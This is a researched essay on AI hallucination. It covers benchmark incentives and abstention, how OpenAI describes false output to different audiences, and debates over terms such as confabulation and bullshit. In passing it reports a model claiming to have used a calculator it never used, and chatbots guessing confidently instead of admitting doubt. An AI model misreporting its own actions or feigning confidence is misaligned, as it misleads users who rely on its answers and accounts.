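The experiment changed the instructions given to finished models and filtered their answers. It is good evidence that scoring affects which methods look worthwhile, but weaker evidence that new benchmarks would lead developers to train more cautious models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 two days after the paper appeared. Live in the Future reports that the model set an accuracy record of 57% on AA-Omniscience with a hallucination rate of 86%, which works out to wrong answers on about 37% of all questions. AA-Omniscience already penalises wrong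 answers in its net score, so a penalty alone is evidently not enough to make developers train more cautious models.

### What abstaining costs

A model that abstains gives up some answers that would have been right, as another result in the same paper shows for GPT-5-mini. With no scoring rule in the question, the model abstained on 63.2% of SimpleQA, and was right on 16.0% and wrong on 20.8%. When told to make its best guess, it abstained on 1.5%, and was right on 21.8% and wrong on 76.7%. Abstaining therefore lost about 6 right answers per hundred questions and avoided about 56 wrong ones. That is a good trade for most purposes, though a user who sees "I don't know" nearly two thirds of the time may disagree.

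Briefly's *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds* reports Xing's prediction that users would soon abandon ChatGPT if it answered "I don't know" even 30% of the time. Xing also argues that working out whether a model is sure enough to answer takes much more computation than guessing, and concludes that the business incentives in consumer AI work against reducing hallucinations.

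The 30% figure seems high for everyday use, since SimpleQA consists of obscure questions and most people ask easier ones. Kalai and colleagues don't propose one threshold for every situation. They point out that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift, and a model that follows stated rules can guess at the acronym and abstain on the weight limit. But they concede that users rarely state a threshold, so the developer or the model has to choose one, and the commercial pressures Xing describes apply to that choice. Their experiment also supports the point about computation, because the consistency check requires generating two answers and comparing them, while a guess requires only one answer.

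A comment about Microsoft's Bing chatbot that Willison (2023) posted in February of that year calls clamping down on hallucinations "super-boring", because the chatbot then says "I don't know" all the time. As a compromise, the comment recommends a less confident tone for doubtful answers. Yona and colleagues later made a similar proposal. This approach counts as success only for people who don't consider a hedged mistake a hallucination.

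### "Dream machines"

Andrej Karpathy rejects the question of whether hallucination can be eliminated. He said in December 2023 that in some sense "hallucination is all LLMs do" (quoted in Willison 2023). He calls the models "dream machines" in which a prompt starts a dream based on the model's hazy recollection of its training documents. The result is usually useful, and people call it a hallucination only when it is false, though the model produces it by the same process.

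If every output is a hallucination, as Karpathy argues, the only way to eliminate hallucination is to stop the model from producing output. The goal is then to guide the output well. Karpathy still accepts that hallucinations can be a problem in personal assistants, The Decoder reports, and he sees ways to make assistants more accurate and reliable.

The remark fairly describes pretraining, in which the same procedure produces both the correct spelling and the invented birthday. As a definition, it is useless for measurement because it would give every model a hallucination rate of 100%. It also fits trained assistants less well, since some decline to answer when they don't recognize a name, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with Michael Batkin.

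### What a user would expect

The mathematics is a good reason not to trust any model to answer every possible question correctly, but it doesn't imply that a model with a good search tool must keep getting birthdays wrong. Someone who has read that hallucination is a permanent limit will expect every future version to hallucinate, and may see little point in comparing models.

Someone who thinks hallucination comes from incentives that can be fixed will expect newer models to make fewer confident errors and to say "I don't know" more often. They might add "answer only if you are more than 90% sure" to an important question. The 2026 results suggest that this instruction would help, but the model would still answer too often.

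If hallucination is how language models normally work, fluency is no evidence that an answer is correct, and reliability has to come partly from checks outside the model. A lawyer who takes this view will look up every case a chatbot cites.

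## What do AI developers tell different audiences?

AI companies describe false output differently in their research papers, system cards, instructions for their own models, help pages and advertisements. These documents also differ on who should check for errors. A lawyer who looks up every case a chatbot cites, for example, is doing work that the developer could have done, at least in part, before releasing the chatbot. OpenAI is the most useful company to examine because it has written about these errors for all of these audiences.

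### A paper and its blog post

OpenAI's paper on why language models hallucinate is dated 4 September 2025, and the blog post about it appeared the next day. In the post, OpenAI defines hallucinations twice, in the opening paragraph as "instances where a model confidently generates an answer that isn't true" and under the next heading as "plausible but false statements generated by language models".

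The two definitions sound alike but cover different errors. If a model says that Adam Kalai's birthday may be 3 July but that it isn't sure, the date is plausible and false, though the model hasn't given it confidently. If it states that Kalai was born on 31 February, the answer is confident and untrue but hardly plausible.

OpenAI's researchers combine the two ideas in the first sentence of the paper's introduction, which refers to "overconfident, plausible falsehoods". Their mathematical definition of an error leaves out confidence and covers any plausible output that contains at least one plausible falsehood. They return to confidence when they discuss later training and ask why models guess instead of admitting doubt.

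The paper also mentions that other researchers define hallucination as output that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt. According to the paper, its result covers this definition too, because it assumes that the training data contain only valid statements, and a false output can't be grounded in those. Real web text also contains false statements. If a model has repeatedly read that Edison invented the light bulb and repeats the claim, its output is a hallucination under the paper's definition but not under the other one. The blog post omits the other definition and the paper's remark that the error differs fundamentally from human perception.

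The post is also more optimistic about the remedy. The paper describes changing how benchmarks score abstentions as a "socio-technical mitigation" that may steer the field towards more trustworthy systems, while the post calls it "a straightforward fix". That description fits the scoring formula, but persuading a whole industry to adopt it is difficult.

Daniel Weisser, chief technology officer at Exxeta, doubts that the industry has the right incentives, because companies also use benchmarks to showcase their models to investors and customers. In *How OpenAI explains why LLMs appear confident when they have no idea*, Weisser regards OpenAI's paper as part of a strategy to build public trust. Weisser offers no direct evidence of OpenAI's motives, but points to omissions in the paper, such as how the company selects its training data and which answers its human raters reward.

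Weisser also recalls that ChatGPT was conspicuously cautious at launch, and says that developers made it more assertive because users wanted authoritative answers. If that is right, some of the guessing comes from product decisions. The paper focuses mostly on benchmarks, a problem that all developers share.

People who read about the paper in the press could get yet another message. The Decoder reported that, according to OpenAI, language models will always hallucinate. OpenAI's post rejects that claim, but the misreading is easy to make because the post also calls hallucinations "a fundamental challenge for all large language models".

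### System cards and technical documentation

OpenAI gave specialists a more careful definition in its 2023 system card for GPT-4, which described two kinds of hallucination. In the *closed-domain* kind, a model that is supposed to use only a given text adds something the text doesn't contain. The *open-domain* kind is false information about the world, given confidently. This is close to the distinction between faithfulness and factuality. The machine-written claim that China had started vaccine trials would be a closed-domain hallucination even if it were true. OpenAI also acknowledged in a note that the word "hallucination" may lead people to think of the model as human.

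Later system cards contain more measurements but do not always explain them better. For example, a specialist reading about GPT-6 Astra learns that its hallucination rate is 4.2%, but not what that is a percentage of.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports factual hallucinations and input hallucinations separately. Google's 2025 model cards for Gemini mention hallucinations as a general limitation of foundation models, the large models on which companies build products. This is accurate, but it doesn't help a reader distinguish Gemini from its competitors.

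Microsoft's technical documentation uses "ungrounded" for output that the supplied material does not support, and "fabrication" for invented content. "Ungrounded" is useful to a company building a customer service bot from its own manuals, because it makes clear that the output is checked against those manuals. If a manual gives the wrong opening hours, a bot that repeats them is grounded but wrong, and the company has to correct the manual.

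### Instructions for the model

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, and consists mostly of instructions to the model. The October 2025 version has separate sections on factual errors, uncertainty and lying, and the first two do not use the word "hallucination" (OpenAI, 2025).

The section on errors says the model should "ensure that all factual claims about the world are correct", a standard that no model could meet. When the model isn't confident enough, it should look the answer up, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer, and it should leave out any doubtful detail that isn't essential. The standard doesn't apply where a reasonable user would not expect the truth, so a model may invent official statistics for a satirical article if the user asks for them. This exception matches Dictionary.com's definition of "hallucinate".

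In the section on uncertainty, OpenAI ranked five outcomes from best to worst. The table shows how the two definitions in the blog post would classify them.

| Outcome, from best to worst | "Confidently generates an answer that isn't true" | "Plausible but false" |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | No | No |
| Hedged right answer | No | No |
| No answer | No | No |
| Hedged wrong answer | No | Yes, if plausible |
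| Confident wrong answer | Yes | Yes, if plausible |

The ranking is more informative than either definition because it counts a hedged mistake as less bad than a confident one but worse than giving no answer. Yona and colleagues, who want models to offer doubtful answers as hypotheses, would presumably accept the first comparison.

However, a ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge and when it should abstain. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −2 points, which are invented values that follow OpenAI's order. A model should then say "I don't know" if its chance of being right is below about 38%, hedge if it is between 38% and 88%, and answer without a hedge above that. Other values in the same order would change both limits, and with some of them hedging would never be worthwhile.

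OpenAI gave the model a rule of thumb to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does. Mentioning doubt is more important when the doubt is greater and when a wrong answer could do more harm. By default, the model should use phrases such as "I think" rather than percentages. The research paper instead proposes giving the model an exact confidence threshold. "I think" is easier to read than "72%", but it doesn't tell a user whether the model would be wrong one time in ten or one time in three.

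The examples are stricter about invented answers than the ranking might suggest. In one, a user asks for a word's MD5 hash, a string of characters that a program computes from the word. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so the model may give it from memory. It can't be expected to have memorised the hash of "gremlin", so it should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool that can compute it. A wrong hash breaks the rules even if it follows "I believe", although OpenAI considers it worse without those words.

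A model can also break the rules by giving up too soon. If a user sets a difficult competition math problem, replying "This question is too hard for me" is a violation. Trying several approaches and then admitting failure is only a minor issue, as is giving a flawed solution with a warning about a doubtful assumption. A vague answer can break the rules too. If asked why one company wants to buy another, a model should report what is known and mark the rest as unconfirmed, rather than reply that it is hard to say.

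OpenAI also gave each instruction a level of authority. The instruction to express uncertainty was a guideline, the weakest level, which users and developers can override implicitly. A company that builds a product on an OpenAI model might ask for short, confident answers and so remove some of the hedges, and its customers would usually not see that instruction. The rule against misleading users, which required the model to be forthright about its confidence, was stronger because only an explicit instruction could override it. The two rules conflict when a company asks for a confident tone but doesn't mention honesty.

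### The 2026 revisions

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, such as a question about a bookstore that doesn't exist. The update also added a section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which, judging by its title, may cover cases such as an assistant claiming to have used a calculator it doesn't have.

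A larger revision followed on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, and it reorganises the guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

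On this description, honesty concerns the model's own state as much as the world. A model that has learned a popular falsehood and repeats it sincerely is not dishonest, just as it would not be lying in the tests by Ren and colleagues. But it is still wrong, and doing work that people can rely on is part of a separate value, care. A user who reads only that the model aims to be honest might reasonably expect its answers to be correct as well.

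Critics disagree about how much the revision changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and in practice, but objected that the new list of risks combines misaligned goals and execution errors under failures that originate with the model. The 2025 version listed them separately and gave an incorrect medication dose as an example of an execution error.

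The distinction is worth keeping for hallucinations too. A model that gives the wrong dose because it recalls a number incorrectly needs better information or more caution. Concealing the right dose is a different problem. OpenAI blurs this distinction by listing Astra's hallucination score among its alignment results.

These instructions are not evidence of what models do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior", and the company warns that its production models don't yet fully follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes that warning in its account of the October version and concludes that only use will show how well the models comply.

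Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is Claude's constitution, which relies more on character and less on rules. Its account of honesty includes calibration, which means Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. A model that hedged everything would avoid confident errors but would still misrepresent how sure it was.

### Help pages, notices and launches

People who use ChatGPT are more likely to see its help pages than the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, an undated page that the company updates occasionally, defines hallucination as producing responses that are "not factually accurate". Its examples are incorrect dates and definitions, fabricated quotes and citations, and overconfident answers to ambiguous or complex questions.

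This definition is broader than the ones in the blog post because the error need not be plausible or confident. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT "might sound confident—even when it's wrong", which makes confidence a common feature of hallucinations but not a requirement. The third example doesn't quite fit the definition, because an overconfident answer to an ambiguous question may be accurate on one reading, and the model's fault is then that it ignored the other.

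The definition is also narrower than some technical ones because it covers factual accuracy but not faithfulness to a document. Someone who uploads a contract and asks for a summary needs to know that the summary may include a clause that isn't in the contract, which may look familiar if it is standard in such contracts. OpenAI advises users to verify references to external documents, but a reader could easily take this to mean documents on the web.

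The page still contains useful advice. It recommends using search for current facts, using a code tool for calculations, and treating ChatGPT's output as a first draft. It also warns that ChatGPT can't reliably tell whether it wrote a piece of text and may make up an answer if asked. This warning is useful for a teacher who suspects a student of cheating, who might expect ChatGPT to recognize its own writing.

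Other public material is less specific. *Responsible and safe use of AI*, an OpenAI training page for ChatGPT users, warns in its introduction that models "may sometimes produce incorrect information". In a shorter notice in ChatGPT itself, the company says that ChatGPT can make mistakes and asks people to check important information. Readers can understand both warnings without knowing what a hallucination is.

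When OpenAI launches a model, it tends to write about the same subject in positive terms. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, from September 2026, credits GPT-6 Astra with "state-of-the-art performance" in areas including factuality. "State-of-the-art" is a ranking, so a buyer learns that the model does better than others on some test, but not how often it is wrong.

### Executives' remarks

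Executives are sometimes blunter than their companies' help pages. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the technologist Andrew Mayne it was interesting that people trust ChatGPT so much, given that AI hallucinates. NDTV quotes him as saying, "It should be the tech that you don't trust that much." This warning is stronger than the notice in the product, but it applies equally to a request for the capital of Australia and a request for case law.

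Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recommended using ChatGPT as a second opinion rather than a main source in an August 2025 interview with The Verge. In its account of the interview, LatestLY adds that GPT-5 still gives incorrect responses about 10% of the time.

That figure is close to both of the error rates that OpenAI reported for gpt-5-main on real traffic, 9.6% of claims and 11.6% of responses. But the version that reasons before answering had about half the error rate, and GPT-5 models made far more errors on obscure questions like those in SimpleQA. Newspaper readers weren't told what the number was a percentage of, what type of question it covered or which version of the model it described, so they might think that one answer in ten is wrong whatever the subject.

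For some products, executives have presented hallucination as an advantage. Shane Orlick, president of Jasper, which sells AI software for writing marketing copy, said that "hallucinations are actually an added bonus", according to Fortune (2023). Orlick's customers were pleased that the software suggested angles they would never have thought of. Most of the definitions that developers now use would not count these suggestions as hallucinations, because an idea for an advertisement is not a factual claim. An invented clinical trial in the copy would count under all of them, but it would not be an advantage.

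Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2025 that he suspected AI models hallucinate less than people do, but in more surprising ways, and that the comparison depends on how one measures hallucination. He was arguing that hallucinations don't stand in the way of human-level AI.

Whether the claim can be tested depends on the definition of hallucination. If it means output that the training data don't support, the comparison is impossible, because nobody can list everything a person has read and heard. If it means output that a source doesn't support, a 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues found BBC journalists and summarisation programs about equal, but few would conclude that the journalists were as unreliable as the programs.

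Confident error is the most promising definition for such a test. Researchers could put the same questions to people and models, allow both to say "I don't know", and compare how many of their unhedged answers are wrong. The result would still depend on the questions. Most people would admit that they don't know the heating value of coal coke, so a model that guessed would do worse than they did. But people would probably make many confident mistakes about what a colleague said in a meeting last month, while a model with a transcript would make few.

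The claim that models make "more surprising" errors than people needs a separate test. Researchers could show participants a set of questions and ask them to predict which ones a model will get wrong and which ones another person will get wrong. If their predictions are less accurate for the model, its errors are more surprising in a sense that matters to users, who have to decide what to check.

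### What changes with the reader

Across its documents, OpenAI words the definition of hallucination differently, gives different causes, and asks different people to do something about the errors.

| Document | Checked against | Role of confidence | Stated cause | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research paper, September 2025 | Facts, with the training data as an alternative | In the introduction, but not in the formal definition | Statistics of pretraining, and benchmarks that reward guessing | Benchmark designers |
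| OpenAI, blog post, September 2025 | Facts | In one of two definitions | The same, in simpler terms | Benchmark designers |
| OpenAI, Model Spec, October 2025 | Facts, where users expect the truth | Makes a wrong answer worse | Limited knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, ambiguity | The model |
| OpenAI, help page, undated | Facts | Common, but not required | Patterns in the training data | The user |

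The causes in the right-hand half of the table are compatible, and each may be a fair summary for its readers, but they have different implications. If models guess because tests reward guessing, developers can change the tests and the training. According to the help page, ChatGPT makes errors "like any language model", and a reader who knows only this explanation will probably conclude that the only remedy is to check the answers. Users are expected to find the errors, although they have the least information about error rates.

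### Is a short notice enough?

There is a good case for keeping public warnings simple. *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* (Willison, 2023) argues that helping people understand the problem is more urgent than debating the most precise term for it. A notice under a text box has room for about a dozen words, and few users would read a list of error types there. The word "mistakes" also covers every definition, including the false birthday, the unsupported summary and the wrong sum, so the warning stays true whatever a researcher would check the output against. An exact error rate would be out of date within months.

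Willison's own simplification, "ChatGPT lies to people," is memorable but goes too far, because it suggests that the model knows the truth and is hiding it. Someone who believes this might try to make the chatbot confess instead of looking up the answer, which would be more useful.

The main objection to the notice is that it leaves out how often errors occur and where. People told to check "important information" will choose what to check by how serious an error would be, which is sensible, but they also need to know how likely an error is. Suppose a person asks a hundred questions, five of the answers are wrong, and each answer takes five minutes to check. Checking them all would take over eight hours. If the person knew that four of the five errors were among the twenty answers about citations and little-known people, they could find those four in an hour and forty minutes.

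The linguist Emily Bender told Fortune that even if developers tuned models to be right more often, the remaining errors would probably be in obscure cases, where readers are less likely to notice them. A person who has seen a chatbot get fifty familiar facts right has little reason to doubt the next answer, even on a subject they can't judge. Bender also said that correct answers are correct "by chance". That is hard to reconcile with a model that answers 79% of difficult specialist questions correctly, but her point about obscure errors doesn't depend on that claim.

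A warning inside the answer could be more useful than a general notice below it. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec suggested that a model unsure about a large part of its response could put a qualifier next to the relevant part, which would show the user which claim is doubtful. But this works only if the model can tell which claims are doubtful, and in the 2026 experiments by Kalai and colleagues, models kept answering too often even when the question stated a heavy penalty for errors. The general notice is still needed for errors the model doesn't flag.

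The help page has more room than the notice, so OpenAI could use it to give error rates for a few common kinds of request, such as summaries, citations and medical questions. The company has already measured errors on real ChatGPT traffic for its system cards. It would have to choose between publishing the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses that contain a major error, and explain the choice in a sentence that non-technical readers can follow.

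## Is "hallucination" the right word?

OpenAI's help page calls false answers "hallucinations", while the notice in ChatGPT warns only of "mistakes". Many critics would like to drop the word "hallucination". Some are psychiatrists, who think it misdescribes the machines and may harm patients. Others want a term that explains the errors better, or see no need for a special term.

### The objection from psychiatry

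In psychiatry, hallucinations are false perceptions. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that language models have no sensory experiences and so cannot mistake one for reality. The word implies that a model consciously perceives things, and they see no evidence that models are conscious. In their view, the model is making things up.

According to *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024), Østergaard and colleagues raised a similar objection in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. They added that a person hallucinates without a stimulus, whereas a model's errors arise from its data and prompts.

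The word can be defended as a metaphor, which doesn't have to match in every respect. People talk about a computer's memory without supposing that the computer recalls its past as a person does. Ji and colleagues defended the word in 2022, claiming only that hallucinated text, like a hallucinated voice, seems real. This is a good defence for readers who recognise the metaphor, but newcomers to chatbots may not.

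The objection is also weaker for speech recognition programs such as OpenAI's Whisper, which turn sound into text. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, accept "hallucination" for these programs. Whisper sometimes writes down words that nobody spoke, more often when the recording is silent or the speech is unclear. Similarly, people who hear voices are more likely to perceive words in ambiguous sounds. The content is similar too, since 38% of Whisper's hallucinations included something harmful, such as violence or a slur, and the voices that patients hear are often threatening. De Boer and colleagues stress that the likeness is only in behaviour, since Whisper's threats come from patterns in its training data and not from emotion.

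The word fits Whisper because Whisper has an input, and its output includes something that isn't in it. The same is true of a summary that mentions China when the article doesn't, and of an agent that tries to click a button that isn't on the screen. On this reasoning, the older technical sense of "hallucination", output unfaithful to a source, is closer to the psychiatric sense than the more famous one, a chatbot making up facts, because a chatbot that invents a birthday has no document to misperceive.

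The other psychiatric objection is that the term stigmatises people who experience hallucinations, as Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) argue in *A Call to Address AI “Hallucinations”*. Østergaard and colleagues were especially worried about schizophrenia, and thought the metaphor could undermine efforts to reduce stigma in psychiatry. This objection applies even if the metaphor is accurate, because it could still lead people to associate these patients with a faulty product.

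Hatem and colleagues do not measure the harm, so its size is hard to judge. They also argue that the word stigmatises AI systems, which is an odd concern for people who want to avoid treating those systems as lifelike. Still, even a small risk to patients would be a reason to prefer another word that worked equally well.

### Is "confabulation" better?

Smith and colleagues propose "confabulation". Someone with severe memory loss may confabulate when asked about last weekend, describing a trip that never happened. The story is usually coherent, and they believe it, so they aren't lying. De Boer and colleagues also prefer this word for the errors of chatbots, which fill a gap with something plausible and have no intent to deceive. The word suits the three invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation well.

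Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also prefers "confabulation", but for a different reason. He told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that people confabulate all the time and that the models are behaving just like people. Smith and colleagues, by contrast, say they don't want to humanise the models. They think the word is more faithful to the technology, and in their comparison of the two terms, the only drawbacks they list for "confabulation" are that fewer people understand it and that it is less evocative.

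They also hope the comparison will suggest better designs. Confabulation often follows damage to the right hemisphere of the brain, which leaves the more literal and overconfident left hemisphere dominant. On this analogy, a language model is like a left hemisphere working alone, and a doctor who checks its output acts as the right hemisphere. Having a doctor check the output is sensible, but people had already reached that conclusion without the analogy.

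Their suggestion that models confabulate because the output is partly random is more doubtful. A model that always picked the most probable word would still produce a date for a birthday it had never seen.

"Confabulation" is open to most of the objections that its supporters make to "hallucination". For example, it implies a memory with gaps. De Boer and colleagues acknowledge that language models have no memories of events, and that a model's "gaps" are limits in its training data or in what its parameters encode. They defend the word as a description of behaviour, as they do for Whisper, but a defender of "hallucination" could make the same argument.

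"Confabulation" is also a clinical word, for a symptom that occurs in dementia, after brain injuries and in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. If "hallucination" stigmatises one group of patients, "confabulation" could stigmatise another, although the risk may be smaller because fewer people know the word. Maleki and colleagues see the same problem with "confabulation" and "delusion".

Hatem and colleagues first suggested "AI confabulations" in a letter to a medical journal, replying to an article by Teva Brender. Brender agreed that "hallucinations" should be replaced but answered that "confabulations" would also make the software sound alive. Hatem and colleagues accepted the point and looked for another word.

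"Confabulation" in its clinical sense is also too narrow to replace "hallucination" altogether. De Boer and colleagues exclude falsehoods that a model learned from errors in its training data, because the model is then "simply misinformed". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* keeps "hallucination" as the general term for a similar reason. Kim and colleagues argue there that "confabulation" properly refers to errors caused by missing or inaccessible knowledge, which are only one of the types they want to study.

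### Indifference to the truth

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater think both clinical words are too kind, and in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024) they proposed "bullshit" instead. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true as long as it has the desired effect.

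Hicks and colleagues argue that a chatbot's purpose is to produce text that reads as if a person wrote it. They object that the model produces true and false sentences in the same way, whereas "hallucination" suggests that it normally perceives the world correctly and sometimes misperceives it. Because a chatbot may have no intentions, they distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves an intent to mislead people about the speaker's agenda, from "soft" bullshit, which involves only a lack of concern for truth. They say ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit.

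"Bullshitting" describes some errors better than any other word. Anthropic's researchers chose it for Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have used a calculator. A gap in the model's memory would not explain why it reported doing something it never did.

"Bullshit" fits less well when developers have trained a model to abstain, just as it would not describe a person who left exam questions blank when unsure. The same version of Claude named a sport for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin, and GPT-5 scored better when the question stated a penalty for wrong answers. In both cases the model's behaviour depended, though imperfectly, on how likely it was to be right.

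Hicks and colleagues could reply that such a model responds to rewards and not to the truth. By that reasoning, a student who leaves a question blank only to avoid losing marks would also be bullshitting, and nobody would say that. Indifference to the truth seems to be a matter of degree, and something that training can change in a model.

In practice, the word "bullshit" also fails to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. A true statement can be bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, because what matters is the speaker's attitude. If everything ChatGPT writes is bullshit, then so is its statement that Paris is the capital of France. Karpathy's remark that hallucination is all that language models do has the same problem.

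### Fabrication, misinformation or plain "error"

Maleki and colleagues favour "fabrication", which they think covers many of the same cases without the negative associations of "hallucination". The word is familiar and accurately describes a citation to a paper that doesn't exist. But fabricating something often means inventing it on purpose, as when a scientist commits fraud by fabricating data, so "fabrication" has negative associations too.

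They also recommend "stochastic parroting" for the cause of the errors, and "hasty generalization", which Østergaard and colleagues suggested, for strong claims based on too little data. "Parroting" is a strange choice. In the literature they review, it means repeating the training data or its patterns, but a model that had really repeated its training data would have given the correct title of Kalai's dissertation or no title.

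Hatem and colleagues gave up "confabulation" and settled on "AI misinformation". People with no knowledge of AI understand the term, and it doesn't compare the software to patients or living things. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for an accurate word, it also suggested "misinformation", but a chatbot's answer is weak evidence here.

"Misinformation" already covers too much. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on how to study AI hallucinations, defines it as any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whether the cause is ignorance, accident or deceit. The article also argues that AI hallucinations are technically and conceptually different from the human kind. A chatbot's false answer and a false rumour posted online both count as misinformation under that definition, but their remedies have little in common. "AI misinformation" could also mean propaganda deliberately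 made with AI.

The Inclusive Naming Initiative's *Word List*, a guide to replacing harmful terms in technology, recommends replacing "hallucinate" where possible, mainly on the grounds that the word lets companies evade responsibility. It also notes that engineers normally call failures bugs, and suggests substitutes including "factual error", "incorrect assertion", "distortion" and "false positive". "Factual error" is clear to everyone, but "false positive" is a mistake, because it means a test result that wrongly shows something is present. "Bug" is also misleading, because it suggests a faulty line of code that someone could find and correct, and no such line causes a model to give a wrong birthday.

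United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'* calls the word lazy and argues that it obscures what is happening. Its examples include a chatbot that invents legal precedents, a picture of a person with three hands, and an assistant that swears it is a human trapped in a computer. Calling all of these hallucinations does hide the differences between them, but so would calling them all errors. A short description of each would be more useful.

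All these replacements are also limited to false output, but researchers who study summaries need a word for unsupported output too. The table applies four of the replacements to three outputs. In the table, "confabulation" has de Boer and colleagues' meaning, and "misinformation" has the broad meaning above. "Fact fabrication" means invented, inaccurate information that was not in the training data, as in a definition that Maleki and colleagues collected.

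| Output | Confabulation | Fact fabrication | Misinformation | Factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A made-up birthday | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Edison invented the light bulb", learned from the training text | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A true claim in a summary that the source does not support | No | No | No | No |

Ji and colleagues' definition of "hallucination" covers the last row, and so does Microsoft's term "ungrounded". A summarisation researcher who switched to "factual error" would therefore have to change what the test counts or use that term in an unusual sense.

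### How researchers use the words

In one of the broadest reviews of the term, Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases in medicine, computing and other fields for work published between January 2013 and the start of October 2023. Of roughly 3,750 records, 333 defined hallucination in language models, either with their own definition or by relying on another paper's.

The definitions had little in common. Even within machine translation, one described hallucinated output as "fluent but irrelevant", another as "fluent but inadequate", and a third as abnormal and unrelated to the source. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions outside computer science from before ChatGPT's launch. After the launch, the word spread to other fields, where authors tended to define it by the problems they had met in their own work.

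The alternatives are no better defined. Maleki and colleagues list the terms that other authors have suggested. Several of those authors didn't define the term they proposed, including one who suggested "confabulation" and one who suggested "fabrication". "Delusion" has been used to mean any false response from an AI, whereas the DREAM report on medical scans uses it only for implausible errors.

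The review can't show how common these alternatives are, because every search required the word "hallucination" and would have missed a paper that used only "confabulation". The researchers also had to narrow some searches. For example, they cut Google Scholar's 17,000 results to 89 by requiring exact phrases.

Other reviews, such as the 2024 audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, have found similar inconsistency. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, by Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues, reviewed 64 studies from 2019 to 2024 in which people judged whether text was hallucinated. The studies varied substantially in their definitions, terminology and methods. Because human judgment is the usual standard for checking automatic detectors, two detectors could both agree with human judges and still detect different things.

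It is less clear whether researchers want a new word. Kim and colleagues report that 40.46% of participants in a study of researchers' views preferred "fabrication". The figure comes from the same 2024 audit, which included a survey of 171 practitioners. It can't be a share of all 171, because 69 people would be 40.35% and 70 would be 40.94%. It could be 53 of 131 people, if some skipped the question, or 70 of 173 answers, if some gave more than one.

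Kim and colleagues don't report how many people answered the question or how it was worded. The wording matters more, because someone who picks "fabrication" from a list of possible replacements may still be happy with "hallucination". The result would be much better evidence of dissatisfaction if the question offered both words. Even then, about 60% chose something other than "fabrication", so the result doesn't show that most researchers want that word.

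### The case for keeping the word

The simplest argument for "hallucination" is that people already know the word. Two dictionaries made it their word of the year in 2023, and *What are Hallucinations (in AI)?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, defines it without suggesting a replacement. Smith and colleagues, who want to replace the term, list its familiarity among its advantages. They add that it captures the creative side of the output, in that the model has produced something new.

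"Hallucination" also suggests that the output looks convincing, which "error" does not. Ji and colleagues say that hallucinations matter because they look fluent and can mislead users. If a chatbot returns a page of random symbols, that is an error, but no one will act on it. A well-formatted reference to a nonexistent medical paper is more dangerous. Hatem and colleagues describe a case in which ChatGPT wrote about two rare diseases and cited papers with identification numbers from PubMed, a database of medical research. The titles were invented, and the numbers belonged to other papers. In a 2023 television interview, Google's developers called such mistakes "errors with confidence", a good phrase that has not caught on.

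Critics can fairly answer that readers who recognize the word may not know which meaning is intended. Someone who learned it in 2023 probably learned that it means false information, and will misunderstand a leaderboard that uses it for summaries unsupported by their source. This is a strong argument for defining the term every time, but a weaker one for replacing it, because people using a new word would still have to decide what to check an output against and whether a hedged mistake counts.

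Changing the word does not ensure an agreed definition. "Confabulation" has been used far less than "hallucination" in AI, yet Farquhar and colleagues and Kim and colleagues have already defined it in conflicting ways.

### What institutions chose

In its 2024 guidance on the risks of generative AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "confabulation" for false content that a system states confidently and that may mislead users. The guidance lists "hallucination" and "fabrication" as colloquial names for the same thing, and notes some commenters' objection that both make the software sound human.

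NIST's definition is far broader than the clinical one. It includes output that departs from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts what the system wrote earlier. A model that confidently credits Edison with the light bulb is confabulating by NIST's definition, even though de Boer and colleagues would call it misinformed. In effect, NIST uses "confabulation" with the usual broad meaning of "hallucination". A company that follows the guidance and also reads the research literature needs to know which meaning of "confabulation" each source uses.

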